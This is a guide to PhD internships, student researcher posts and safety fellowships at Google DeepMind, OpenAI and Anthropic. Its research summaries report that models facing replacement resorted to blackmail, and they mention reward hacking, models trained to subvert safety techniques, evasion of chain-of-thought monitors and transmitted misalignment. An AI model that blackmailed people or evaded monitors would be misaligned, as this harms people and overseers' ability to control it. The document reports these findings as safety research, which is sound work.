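# PhD internships and student researcher roles as a route to safety teams at frontier AI labs

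## What frontier lab safety teams do, whom they hire, and the kinds of temporary post

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Google DeepMind (Google's AI research division), OpenAI and Anthropic are three examples, and each has safety teams, whose main work is preventing severe harm from AI systems. Some PhD students take a placement at one of these companies, a paid research post lasting a few months inside one of the lab's own teams, hoping to work on safety while there or to return later in a permanent job. Their chances depend heavily on the company. Google runs standing programs for students, whereas Anthropic does not currently offer internships, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

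### What the teams work on

Much of the work falls under alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. At Google DeepMind the main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a wide range of projects. Some staff build monitors for AI agents or work on aligning Google's Gemini models. Others work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, or look for ways a weak overseer could judge a much stronger AI system. The team also tests models for signs of misalignment and helps assess severe risks before Google releases a model.

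OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from mid-2026, describes the Alignment Science team's research on training models to follow what a user asked for, check their work and report honestly where they fell short. One recent strand concerns "confessions", in which the model answers and then reports failures such as reward hacking, which is gaming the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic's team of the same name covers more topics. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists defenses against misuse, the possible welfare of AI models, and the deliberate creation of misaligned models to study how such failures arise, among others. In one sample project, researchers train a language model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds.

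One example of ASAT's daily research is its extensive work on monitoring models' written reasoning. Current models often write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a second system could read it and raise an alarm if the model is planning something harmful. But Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years ago, the prevailing opinion was that this reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it did not reflect what really produced the answer, and so was useless for monitoring.

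ASAT thought this was wrong, arguing that the role of the written steps depends on how hard the task is. A model can solve an easy task without them, so they may play little part in how it reaches the answer. When a task takes a lot of reasoning, the model can't solve it without the written steps, so they must contain the relevant information. Many of the most worrying kinds of misbehavior would be hard tasks in this sense. In experiments, the team found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought to do the task. It also defined a measure, opaque serial depth, of how far the argument still applies to new model designs that do more of their reasoning outside the visible text.

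Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that the argument has a gap, because a text can contain information that no one can understand. So the team built an automatic rater for how legible the reasoning is, and studied which kinds of training would make it less legible. It also worked with Google's security teams to put monitors on the AI agents that Google uses internally.

A university group with access to open models could do some of this work, but it could not put safety techniques into a lab's production models, and that part of the work is growing. Shah and Farquhar say that ASAT now focuses more on "landing things in production", and OpenAI likewise wants its alignment researchers to build promising techniques into the models it deploys. A student who pictures a safety team as a small academic department inside a company is probably wrong, or at least out of date.

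### Whom they hire for permanent jobs

Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say that ASAT especially wants mission alignment, agency and teamwork. Mission alignment means accepting that AGI might come soon, that it creates unprecedented and potentially existential risks, and that people on the team have a responsibility to do something about it. Team members can still argue about the details, and Farquhar and Shah report significant disagreement about the best plan. Agency means starting work without being told to and making decent choices under deep uncertainty.

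Researchers also have to be fairly skilled engineers, though some roles do not need an experienced researcher. Engineering skill is now judged mostly by how productive a person is with strong coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Candidates may use these agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most who choose not to use them to fail.

The hiring process runs in this order:

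1. The candidate applies, ideally with a note of two blunt paragraphs, one on why they would fit and one on why they want to work with the team.
2. Staff screen the CVs and the notes.
3. Candidates who pass have a short screening interview, which does not reward long practice and contains no stock programming puzzles.
4. A fairly small number go on to a "remote onsite" of about four interviews on a range of topics.
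5. A very small number reach interviews that match them to a particular team.

The formal requirements are lower than a PhD student might fear. For a London post, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years of software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and some experience of working with research teams. Years spent on a machine-learning PhD would plausibly count toward the three, though the company does not say so. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 hiring post for the same team that even research scientists do not need a PhD if they can show comparable research skill.

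Farquhar and Shah describe no route for students in their post, but one exists. According to LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026), Kaufmann, a PhD student at the university, began six months in London on the Amplified Oversight team on June 8, 2026. The team studies how people can oversee models more capable than themselves. This single case does not show how often students get such posts.

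OpenAI comes closest to asking for a doctorate. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment*, still up in November 2026, it asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field, along with strong engineering skills and a deep understanding of alignment methods. It also wants someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behavior into an experiment and decide what the evidence supports, which is roughly what a good PhD in an empirical field teaches. The pay range is $295,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI's advertisement for its Alignment Science team doesn't mention a degree. For that team, it wants people who have hands-on experience with large models and a strong record in technical problem solving, which can include mathematics contests or competitive programming, and who "do not need close day-to-day handholding".

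According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, the company's general hiring process starts with a résumé review, which takes about a week, and an introductory call with a recruiter or the hiring manager. Candidates then complete one or more skills assessments, such as a pair-coding session or a take-home project, and four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. They should hear back within a week of the final interviews, and the recruiter may ask for references at that stage.

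Anthropic puts the least weight on credentials. It reports that about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no previous experience in machine learning. These groups may overlap considerably, since a physicist with a doctorate could belong to both. The figures also cover all technical staff, so those for the safety teams could be quite different. The company advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés. It interviews by video, with live coding for technical roles, and lets candidates look things up during the interview. For its Alignment Science team, Anthropic wanted significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work.

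A PhD helps at all three labs, but none strictly requires one. They do require proof that a person can run experiments on large models and write the code, and that the person takes the risks seriously, a requirement Google DeepMind states most explicitly. A doctoral student in machine learning may already have proof of the technical skills. Taking the risks seriously is harder to show on paper, which is one reason a temporary post looks attractive.

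### Four kinds of temporary post

The titles are confusing, partly because the companies use them loosely: Google DeepMind calls its student researcher posts "paid internships".

- A **student researcher** is an enrolled student whom Google hires onto one research project for a limited time. The stay lasts 12 to 24 weeks, according to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*.
- A **research intern** is a PhD student who works full-time for a set period, usually a summer.
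- A **resident** holds a fixed-term, salaried research post, often as a way into AI from another field.
- A **fellow** joins a funded program of some months in which a mentor supervises safety research, usually without becoming an employee of the mentor's lab.

Four questions distinguish these posts better than their titles do. In the table, "host" means the employee who proposes a project and supervises the student.

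| Post | Who employs the person? | Do they see internal models and code? | Who picks them? | Can a job follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student researcher | Google | Unstated; probably varies by project | Probably the host's team | Not directly, on the US terms for PhD students in autumn 2026 |
| Research intern | The company | Unstated at Google | Probably the host, at Google | Unstated at Google |
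| Resident | The lab, at OpenAI | Very likely | The lab | Yes, for some |
| Fellow | Usually not the lab | Little or nothing | The program, with matching to a mentor | Yes, without any promise |

The access column involves the most guesswork. Neither Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026) nor its *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026) mentions access to internal models. A student on a Google DeepMind team presumably uses some of the company's internal tools, but not necessarily an unreleased Gemini model. The terms for fellows are much clearer. OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Fellowship ruled out internal system access and offered credits for its public API instead. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 fellowship that they would mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) places residents inside research teams as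 full-time employees for six months, and it is hard to see how they could do that work without internal access.

There is little evidence about who selects student researchers. Google considers each applicant for projects across all its research teams. In Glassdoor's *Google DeepMind Interview*, one anonymous candidate reported in February 2026 that a researcher from the relevant team ran the first interview and went through the résumé in depth. If that is typical, a student needs to persuade a particular researcher more than a central admissions office. By contrast, an outside organization called Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship.

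The last column matters most to students who want a permanent job. Moving from a temporary post to a permanent one at the same company is usually called conversion, and Google labels its autumn 2026 student researcher post "non-conversion eligible". Residencies allow conversion, but they are a poor fit for doctoral students in machine learning. The manager of OpenAI's program said that residents are not people pursuing PhDs in machine learning or AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025). The program's 2026 advertisement is worded more broadly, but the candidates it gives as examples are still self-taught engineers and researchers from fields like physics. Anthropic aimed the residency round that closed in November 2026 at professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers.

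### Why a PhD student might want a placement

The most ordinary reason to want a temporary post is supervision. A student whose own supervisor works on something else may have nobody nearby who can tell a promising safety project from a dull one, and a host on a safety team can. This could matter because OpenAI wants permanent staff who already work without close guidance, and people have to learn to do that somewhere.

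In its 2025 post, Google DeepMind said that being inside a lab is a real advantage for research that needs a great deal of computing power, the weights of the best models (the learned numbers that make up a model), or confidential knowledge about the research frontier. For other projects, Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, was more likely to recommend a collaboration with outsiders. Shah also said that research on tiny models that fit on a single chip would go faster on outside infrastructure, because Google's systems make everything "medium hard". A student with a small-model project might therefore lose time by moving it inside. A student whose project does need internal resources benefits only if the lab grants access to them.

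A PhD student needs publishable work, which a permanent employee may not. OpenAI describes publishable results as part of its alignment researchers' job. At Google DeepMind, publication seems to depend on the topic. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the effort in amplified oversight goes into experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide, and that this work is still unpublished. Most of the team's work on mitigations is also unpublished. A student could therefore join the right team and still have nothing to put in a thesis.

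Students also hope that a temporary post will give them a reference and a trial period. Farquhar and Shah admit that mission alignment is especially hard to judge from a CV, and they ask applicants whose past jobs do not visibly address extreme risks to explain why they want to change direction. After several months on a safety team, a student would already have answered that question, and a host who has watched them work for that long knows far more than four interviews could reveal. The student also gets to try out the work, and may find that they enjoy getting a monitor to work in a live product or that they would much rather choose their own problems at the university.

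## Google's Student Researcher program and PhD research internship

Google has two programs for PhD students. The Student Researcher program's hours and dates depend on the team, while the research internship is a more conventional summer job. They are easy to confuse because their entry requirements are almost identical and job boards list both as internships. For someone who wants to work on safety, the most important differences are that Google mentions DeepMind as a possible destination only in its student researcher advertisement, and that it rules out converting that role, but not the internship, to a permanent job.

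### Terms and timing

Google posted its latest US terms for student researchers in July 2026 and its terms for research interns in August. The student researcher advertisement doesn't specify the length or hours, so those in the table come from Google DeepMind's page.

| | Student researcher, fall 2026 | Research intern, summer 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of PhD | Any year | Penultimate year |
| Length | 12 to 24 weeks | 12 to 14 weeks |
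| Hours | At least four days a week | Full-time |
| Start | August to December 2026 | Summer 2027 |
| Last day to apply | November 27, 2026 | February 26, 2027 |
| Research divisions named | Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud | Google Research |
| Conversion | No | Not stated |

Which program a student can apply to often depends on their year. Google wants research interns who are about a year from finishing their PhD, and in its Canadian advertisement it directs students in earlier years to the student researcher openings. A second-year student can therefore apply only to the student researcher program, while a student in the penultimate year can presumably apply to both. Neither program requires a background in AI safety. Google asks for a PhD in progress in computer science or another technical field, which can include economics or linguistics, and for experience in one area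 of computer science. It prefers applicants who have worked as researchers and published at major venues.

As of early December 2026, only the internship is clearly open, and only in North America. The fall window for student researchers has closed. Google accepted applications for the previous round, *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026*, until July 17 and posted the fall advertisement four days later, so there may be little gap between rounds.

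It is unclear whether the 2027 round has opened. Isaac O (2026) announced it on October 14 in *Google Student Researcher Program 2027*, on a website for scholarships and internships, but the page's address suggests that the article was originally about the 2025 program. In a guide updated the same month, the careers company Extern still described the 2027 postings as upcoming. Google's careers site is the place to check, and its terms take precedence over the copies on job boards, which can stay online after Google has changed or withdrawn the original.

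Location can make a student ineligible. Both US posts require the student to stay in the United States throughout. Both list San Francisco among their offices, and it is one of the two cities where Farquhar and Shah think most people on ASAT, DeepMind's main safety team, will be most productive. The internship looks less promising for students who want to work in London, the other city. Google's *Research Scientist PhD Intern, 2026* (2025) offered European students London, Zürich or Munich, but *Research Scientist PhD Intern, 2027* offers Zürich, Munich or Paris.

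The European internship lasts 13 to 17 weeks, longer than the American one, and also accepts final-year students. Google doesn't sponsor visas for it, and applications closed on October 23. Google may have a separate advertisement for London. If it doesn't, a European student who wants to spend summer 2027 with ASAT's London staff would probably have to go as a student researcher, as Timo Kaufmann of LMU Munich did in 2026.

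Google and Google DeepMind give conflicting accounts of remote work for student researchers. Google's general advertisement says students may work from the office or from home, depending on the project and the host. Google DeepMind requires them to work in person at a Google office alongside the host team. DeepMind's page could be out of date, since in August 2026 it still invited applications for the 2025–2026 cycle, but its advertisement for master's student researchers in Paris and Grenoble also ruled out remote work. The general advertisement covers many teams across Google, and some of them may well let students work from home, but a student aiming for DeepMind will probably need to move.

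### From the form to a match

To apply, a student uploads a CV and transcript, gives an expected graduation date and picks preferred offices. Google then considers student researchers for projects at Google DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud and other teams.

Google doesn't ask students for a note like the one ASAT invites from candidates for permanent jobs, so evidence that a student cares about safety probably has to be in the CV. In Canada, Google discloses that it uses AI tools to help assess candidates, which is another reason to describe safety projects plainly instead of hoping a reader will infer them from a paper's title.

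Google reviews applications as they arrive and may close the form before the official deadline if all the projects are full. For fall 2026, start dates typically ran from August to December, so a student who applied in the last week of November would have had only about a month to interview, match with a team and begin.

Google warns research intern applicants that a reply can take more than 90 days, and that if they hear nothing for three months, it has probably chosen other people for that role. Recruiters may still contact them about a different role. A student who applies on the February 26 deadline might hear nothing until the end of May.

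Evidence about the interviews is thin and fairly old. *Student Opportunities*, an information sheet from about 2024 by Google's quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, describes two phone interviews about research for student researchers. Interviewers adapt the early questions to the candidate's area and assess research knowledge, problem solving and the quality of past work, among other things. For the internship, candidates may first get a survey, and recruiters then arrange phone interviews.

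An anonymous PhD student in Glassdoor's *Graduate Student Researcher Interview* (2025) went through a similar process in October 2023. The student had one research interview and one with the matched team, but no coding interview, and it all took three weeks. If this is still typical, students should spend more of their preparation time on explaining their own research than on programming puzzles. A safety team could still add a coding test, because ASAT puts a lot of weight on engineering when it hires permanent staff.

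### Why a host matters

Students who use the general form apply to a pool that covers every research team at Google, not to a safety team. For permanent jobs, Google DeepMind advertises posts on the AGI safety and alignment team (ASAT) by name. A student's match depends on which employees want a student that season and what projects they have proposed. If nobody on ASAT has proposed a project, there is presumably no place on the team for even an excellent applicant. If a researcher wants help with monitoring AI agents, a student who has already built a monitor may be chosen over one with more publications on other topics.

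It helps to find a possible host before applying, or at the same time. Eric Wieser worked at DeepMind on combining machine learning with formal mathematics (mathematics that a computer can check). In January 2024, he publicly invited anyone interested in working with him and his colleagues to email a team address and also apply through the general form when it opened (Wieser, 2024, *Student Researcher Program at Google Deepmind*). From the emails, the team would know whose applications to look for.

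In ASAT's July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah ask readers not to email team members individually with questions, because they get too many messages to answer. A cold email to the head of the team therefore probably won't work.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, Niklas Lauffer, a PhD student with a research job lined up at DeepMind, recommends writing a thoughtful email to a graduate student or early-career researcher in the area. The advice is for people looking for mentors in cooperative AI, a small field that studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people, but it seems sensible for safety research too.

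A junior member of ASAT might be able to take on a student, since most team members chose their own projects in 2025. They had to find enough collaborators and persuade Rohin Shah that the work could plausibly make AI safer. But the team hasn't published its rules for hosting students, and a willing researcher may still need a budget or a manager's approval.

DeepMind has had at least one more direct channel. Google DeepMind used its *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* to gauge interest in full-time London internships on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. Bachelor's, master's and PhD students could respond. They had to describe their research interests, their most exciting recent project, and a project by someone else that they had enjoyed reading about and why. A potential host would learn much more about a student's taste in research from these answers than from a transcript.

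The form was online in November 2025, but it is unclear whether it is still live or whether anyone still reads the answers. Submitting it guaranteed only that an applicant's interest would be recorded. The mix of topics suggests that the hosts may have worked on the security and privacy of machine learning, which partly overlaps with ASAT's work. If the form still works, it is worth spending half an hour on, but only in addition to the general application.

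### What "non-conversion eligible" means

In its fall 2026 terms, Google aims the US student researcher program at students who "will not be seeking full time employment following this role", because the program is "non-conversion eligible". Google doesn't define the phrase. At companies that convert interns, a manager can usually recommend an intern for a permanent job at the end of the internship, and the intern then skips some or all of the ordinary hiring process. Student researchers probably don't have this option.

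The rule mainly hurts students who are about to graduate. Someone who finishes a placement in December and a thesis in the spring will be looking for work almost immediately, and Google prefers students who will return to their degree. A student with two years left loses much less because they couldn't have taken a permanent job yet. In Canada, Google words this less strictly, describing the role as a better fit for students who are not looking for full-time work afterwards.

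The terms do not bar former student researchers from applying for permanent jobs. ASAT takes applications from the public, and its hiring process usually lasts at least a couple of months. Former student researchers would presumably go through the same interviews as everyone else, but they would have several months of safety research on their CVs and perhaps a host willing to recommend them.

Google doesn't explain how soon after a placement a job application would count as "following this role". A student who hopes to apply within a few months should ask the recruiter, ideally before accepting the place.

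Google's US, Canadian and European terms for research interns don't mention conversion to a full-time job. The timing would suit conversion well, because a student who impressed the team in the summer before the final year could accept an offer and start after the thesis. A blog post by List (2013) describes a former PhD intern who took roughly this path, applying for a full-time job at Google because of the internship and starting straight after the dissertation. But that was thirteen years ago, and the intern still had to apply.

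Google posted the non-conversion rule for student researchers only a month before it advertised the internship, so the rule's absence from the internship terms may well be deliberate. Conversion is probably possible for interns, but this is a guess based on that omission, and a recruiter could easily correct it.

The internship is also a less certain way into DeepMind. That advertisement is mainly about Google Research, and its topics range from machine perception to data storage, with privacy perhaps the closest to safety. Extern's guide to DeepMind internships lists five tracks and leaves out the research internship, although Extern is a careers company and a weak source on this. A student in the penultimate year may therefore have to choose between a better chance of working at DeepMind now and a better chance of a job offer from another part of Google.

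### Students who reached a safety team

Kaufmann is the clearest recent example of a student who got in. The six-month stay that LMU Munich announced in June should end within days, and its length is at or slightly over the program's upper limit. Neither the project's outcome nor Kaufmann's next post is public yet. The lack of a paper wouldn't mean much at this stage, since papers often appear months after the work. ASAT still had not published its main experiments on amplified oversight in July.

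Other researchers' careers provide weaker evidence that student placements lead to safety jobs. David Lindner is a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, according to *David Lindner*, a profile from MATS, a fellowship program in which Lindner supervises research. Lindner works on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims. This work includes MONA, a training method that reduces reward hacking when a model acts over many steps, and tests of whether models can act stealthily or recognize the situation they are in. The profile covers Lindner's current research and doesn't mention a student placement, so it doesn't show whether one led to the job.

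Lauffer will go straight from a PhD to a DeepMind post in agentic safety. The work, as described to the Cooperative AI Foundation, is to enforce safety guarantees on AI agents that act in the real world. This shows that DeepMind hires new PhDs for safety research. But it is unclear whether Lauffer had a placement there first, and a student can't conclude from this case that a placement is necessary or even helpful.

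More named examples wouldn't give a success rate, though they would make the route look more real. Universities announce that a student is going to DeepMind, and researchers list their current jobs on their profiles. Hardly anyone writes about applying and never hearing back, or about a summer on a safety team that convinced them to do something else. Working out the odds would require following everyone who applied for this kind of work, including the people who never got an interview. Google could probably do this from its own records, at least for people who later applied for its permanent jobs.

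### How many places there are

There is no published count of places or applicants for either program, or for the safety teams. Google's PhD Fellowship, which is easy to mistake for a placement, is a funding award and does not include a place on a Google team. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) reports that Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, is giving $13 million to support 148 researchers worldwide. An older information sheet from Google Quantum AI describes up to two years of funding for tuition and fees, with universities nominating the candidates.

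An acceptance rate of 2 to 5 percent also circulates online. Extern attributes it to "community estimates" and applies it to all Google internships, so it would combine undergraduate software engineers with doctoral researchers. The rate is also hard to reconcile with Extern's claim that Google receives thousands of internship applications every day. Even 2,000 a day would be about 730,000 a year, and accepting 2 to 5 percent would mean roughly 15,000 to 37,000 interns. That seems far too many, unless most applicants apply for several posts and the rate is calculated per person, not per application.

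Even an accurate average acceptance rate would be a poor guide to a student's chances of joining a safety team. Their chances are probably much better than average if a researcher on the team already has a project in mind for them. A student without a host depends on someone on the team proposing a suitable project and then finding their CV in a pool shared by all of Google's research teams.

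## OpenAI and Anthropic: internships, residencies and safety fellowships

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public equivalent of Google's student researcher program. The PhD internship that OpenAI advertised for 2026 was in systems engineering, and Anthropic currently has no internships. Students who want to spend a few months with either company's safety researchers will mostly need a fellowship, and fellows usually work outside the company's own systems.

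### OpenAI's internship for PhD students

OpenAI's *Software Engineer Systems Research Internship, Applied Emerging Talent (Summer 2026)* was a 13-week position in San Francisco. OpenAI could extend it to 26 weeks if the team needed help and the intern was willing and had done well. It paid $67 an hour, according to a second listing, *Software Engineer Systems Research Intern*. Interns joined the Applied team, which turns OpenAI's research into products.

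Systems research aims to make large computing systems fast and reliable. An intern might suspect that a change would reduce delays, check this against measurements from OpenAI's production systems, then build the change and run benchmarks. Topics included storage, networking and how to schedule work on the chips that train and run models. OpenAI also listed publication in journals and conferences as a step in some projects, which could help a student who needs thesis chapters, but it did not promise publication.

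The internship looks like a weak route to a safety team. Applicants had to be doing systems research already, and the topic closest to safety was evaluation infrastructure, the software that runs tests on models. A student who built some of it would have useful engineering experience to show a safety team, but little evidence that they cared about the risks. OpenAI didn't mention converting internships into permanent jobs.

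OpenAI invites applications for internships, residencies and full-time roles on its early-career page, but names no internship in alignment or safety. There is no public sign of one for 2026 or 2027. A team could still take on a student it already knows without advertising. A student who suspects that a team does this could check its recent papers, since authors often note that they did the work as interns.

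Some students join a safety team without taking a temporary post. Micah Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team while on leave from a PhD in AI alignment at UC Berkeley, according to the MATS mentor profile *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*. Korbak and Carroll also supervise research through the MATS fellowship, and they accept PhD students whose paper will be part of their thesis. For a student who mainly wants guidance from an OpenAI safety researcher, MATS may be better than anything OpenAI offers.

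### The Residency and the early-career cohort

OpenAI's six-month Residency suits a PhD student in physics or neuroscience better than one in machine learning. But OpenAI expects residents to be open to a full-time role afterwards, which is awkward for anyone with two years left on their thesis.

OpenAI doesn't specify which research teams take residents, so a resident could join a safety team, but this is far from certain. Candidates take several technical assessments over a number of weeks. OpenAI last advertised the residency on December 2, 2025, and planned to start interviewing in January. If it keeps to that schedule, the next round is due about now.

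OpenAI's early-career cohort is a way into a permanent job. In April 2026, the company advertised for a small group to start as full-time staff on June 3 (*Research Scientist / Research Engineer*). They would spend the first month in a research bootcamp, learning OpenAI's tools and meeting researchers from several teams, and then go through a matching process to find a permanent team. A new hire could presumably ask for safety work, but would have to accept the job before knowing whether they would get it.

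OpenAI designed the cohort mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates who have excelled in mathematics or programming contests. Someone who has just finished a PhD might count as a recent graduate, and OpenAI lists research in machine learning or mathematics as desirable. A current PhD student would have to leave the PhD or take a long break to join.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for people outside the company. It began on September 14 and runs until February 5, 2027. Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25, so a student might have waited nearly three months before planning the autumn.

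OpenAI welcomed applicants from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction, and put research ability ahead of credentials. The announcement did not exclude PhD students, though the detailed eligibility rules were in the application form. The priority topics extended beyond alignment to ethics, methods that protect privacy, and severe misuse.

Each fellow works with an OpenAI mentor and has to produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. This suits PhD students, who could include any of these in a thesis. Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at the offices of Constellation, which is also Anthropic's recruiting partner for its fellowship. Fellows don't have internal access, so they can test how a public model behaves as an agent, but can't study an unreleased model or the monitors that OpenAI runs on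 its own agents.

OpenAI has not published the size of the cohort or the number of applicants, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The first fellows are still in the program, so there are no job outcomes yet. OpenAI didn't mention later jobs when it announced the program, and it is unclear whether the pilot will have a second round.

OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Farrow reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams, one working on superalignment (controlling AI much smarter than people) and one on readiness for AGI. OpenAI probably began planning the fellowship before the article appeared, since it had already arranged a partner, a workspace and a schedule, though the timing makes the fellowship look like a response to bad press. The dissolved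 teams matter more to students than the timing, because a safety team that supervises a fellow this winter might not exist when the fellow finishes a PhD and wants a job.

### Anthropic before the Fellows Program

It is unclear whether Anthropic hired PhD interns in earlier years, but it had other ways to bring in newcomers. Its advertisement *Resident*, online in April 2024, offered 6 to 12 months of mentored research to people from other fields who wanted to move into machine learning. Its researchers also worked with outsiders less formally. When Anthropic launched the Fellows Program, it reported about a dozen such projects in the previous year, many of them published at top venues.

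Anthropic's Fellows Program began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot with 10 to 15 places. It was intended mainly for mid-career professionals but was open to people at any stage, including those with coursework, as long as they could spend 40 hours a week on their research. Fellows were not Anthropic employees. The aim was for every fellow to write a paper as first or joint first author.

### How the Fellows Program works now

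Anthropic's fellowship now lasts four months, and the company says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, a lot more than most PhD students can spend. Anthropic wants the results to be public.

A good deal of safety research is possible with open-source models and public interfaces. In one project, fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model trained on number sequences written by a model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. The effect can also transmit misalignment, and it persists even when the data is carefully filtered, but it only occurs when both models started from the same base model. Other fellows put 16 leading models in simulated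 companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models from several labs resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail.

Fellows' work can also reach Anthropic's products, even when the fellows lack internal access. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The method could block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls it a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. Someone on staff presumably had to put the method into production.

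Immigration rules exclude many students. For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic required fellows to have the right to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada, and to stay in that country throughout. It sponsors visas for permanent staff but not for fellows. A student in Paris who can only work in the European Union couldn't take part, even remotely. Foreign students at American universities would need to check whether their visa allows four months of full-time work off campus.

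Anthropic also wants fellows who would be interested in working there full-time. This doesn't bar students who plan to finish a PhD first, but the program suits a final-year student better than a second-year one. Students who can't commit to the full four months can still apply and explain their constraints.

An Anthropic fellow is no longer necessarily a safety researcher. By April 2026, Anthropic had expanded the program to five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts (Anthropic, 2026). Some sample projects in reinforcement learning are about safety, but another involves making Claude more capable in the fellow's area of expertise. Anthropic considers applicants for every workstream by default and asks for their preferences, so a student who wants only safety work should say so.

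Two other Anthropic programs have confusingly similar names but don't involve research. *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a yearlong program in which 1,000 early-career people help American nonprofits use AI, and *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) announces training for engineers at companies such as Accenture and Morgan Stanley.

### The odds of becoming a fellow

In fall 2025, Anthropic's safety fellowship had 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications, according to the guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. That is at most 1.6 percent, though the share of applicants offered a place may have been a little higher if some declined.

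The program has grown a lot since then. The pilot and the fall 2025 cohort would together account for fewer than 50 of the 200-plus fellows, so well over 100 must have come through other cohorts. The number of applications has probably risen too, but Anthropic hasn't published it, so the 1.6 percent is only a rough guide to a 2027 applicant's chances. Applications for the January cohort closed on October 18, but Anthropic accepts applications for later cohorts on a rolling basis.

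Anthropic doesn't require applicants to have a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, but this may give the wrong idea of the competition. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time, paid safety fellowship has at least one first-author paper in the main track of a top machine-learning conference, or the equivalent. Many machine-learning PhD students will have that by their third or fourth year, so they may be better placed than the average applicant.

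Selection involves an application with a reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and finally a discussion about research. Candidates must be fluent in Python.

### How many fellows get jobs

Anthropic has published three figures for what happens to fellows, and they don't measure the same thing.

| Published | Cohorts counted | Share of fellows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Those before the May 2026 cohort | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer |
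| April 2026 | Those before the July 2026 cohort | 25 to 50% | Received a full-time offer |
| By November 2026 | "Past cohorts" | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

The first two figures count all offers, including any that fellows turned down, while the third counts only fellows who took a job in safety. All three could be true. If 45 percent of fellows got offers and some of them went elsewhere, 36 percent might have joined.

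The change between January and April is harder to interpret. "25-50%" most naturally means that cohorts varied, with about a quarter of fellows getting offers in the worst one and half in the best. Anthropic also narrowed its claim about papers. In January it said that over 80 percent of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced them, but in April it said this of only one earlier cohort. According to the latest figure, over 65 percent of all fellows have published work, but recent fellows have had less time to do so. These figures don't prove that later cohorts did worse, but a student's chance of an offer is probably nearer to one in three than one in two.

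Even one in three is a high rate for a program that doesn't guarantee a job, but an applicant's chances are much lower. If the fall 2025 cohort matched the average, about a dozen of its 32 fellows got jobs at Anthropic, from more than 2,000 applications. The program had also selected strong candidates who wanted to work there. Some of them would surely have been hired if they had applied directly, so the rate doesn't show how much the fellowship itself helps.

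Anthropic hires from its fellows program, whereas Google's student researcher posts in the US are not eligible for conversion. Anthropic has not said how many of the fellows it hired were PhD students, or whether any of them were able to finish a thesis first.

### Fellowships for PhDs outside computer science

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post is a four-month fellowship for people who hold or are completing a doctorate, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. The fields are philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, and equivalent research experience also counts. The fellowship runs from January 12 to May 8, 2027, and applications closed on October 28.

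These fellows get internal evaluation tools and frontier Claude models, which the safety fellows mostly work without. They mainly test and improve how well Claude reasons about questions that have no single checkable answer. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and a legal scholar might build a dataset on the law of AI. The work is mainly about making Claude more capable, though Anthropic mentions AI safety as one of the fields where such reasoning matters, and a model that reasons well about ethics could plausibly be safer. A philosophy student who wants to reduce severe risks from AI should ask about the specific project before accepting.

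As with the safety fellowship, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas, and these fellows must already be able to work in the US. Their legal employer is an outside firm, which hires them on a fixed-term contract.

### Does Anthropic now prefer senior people?

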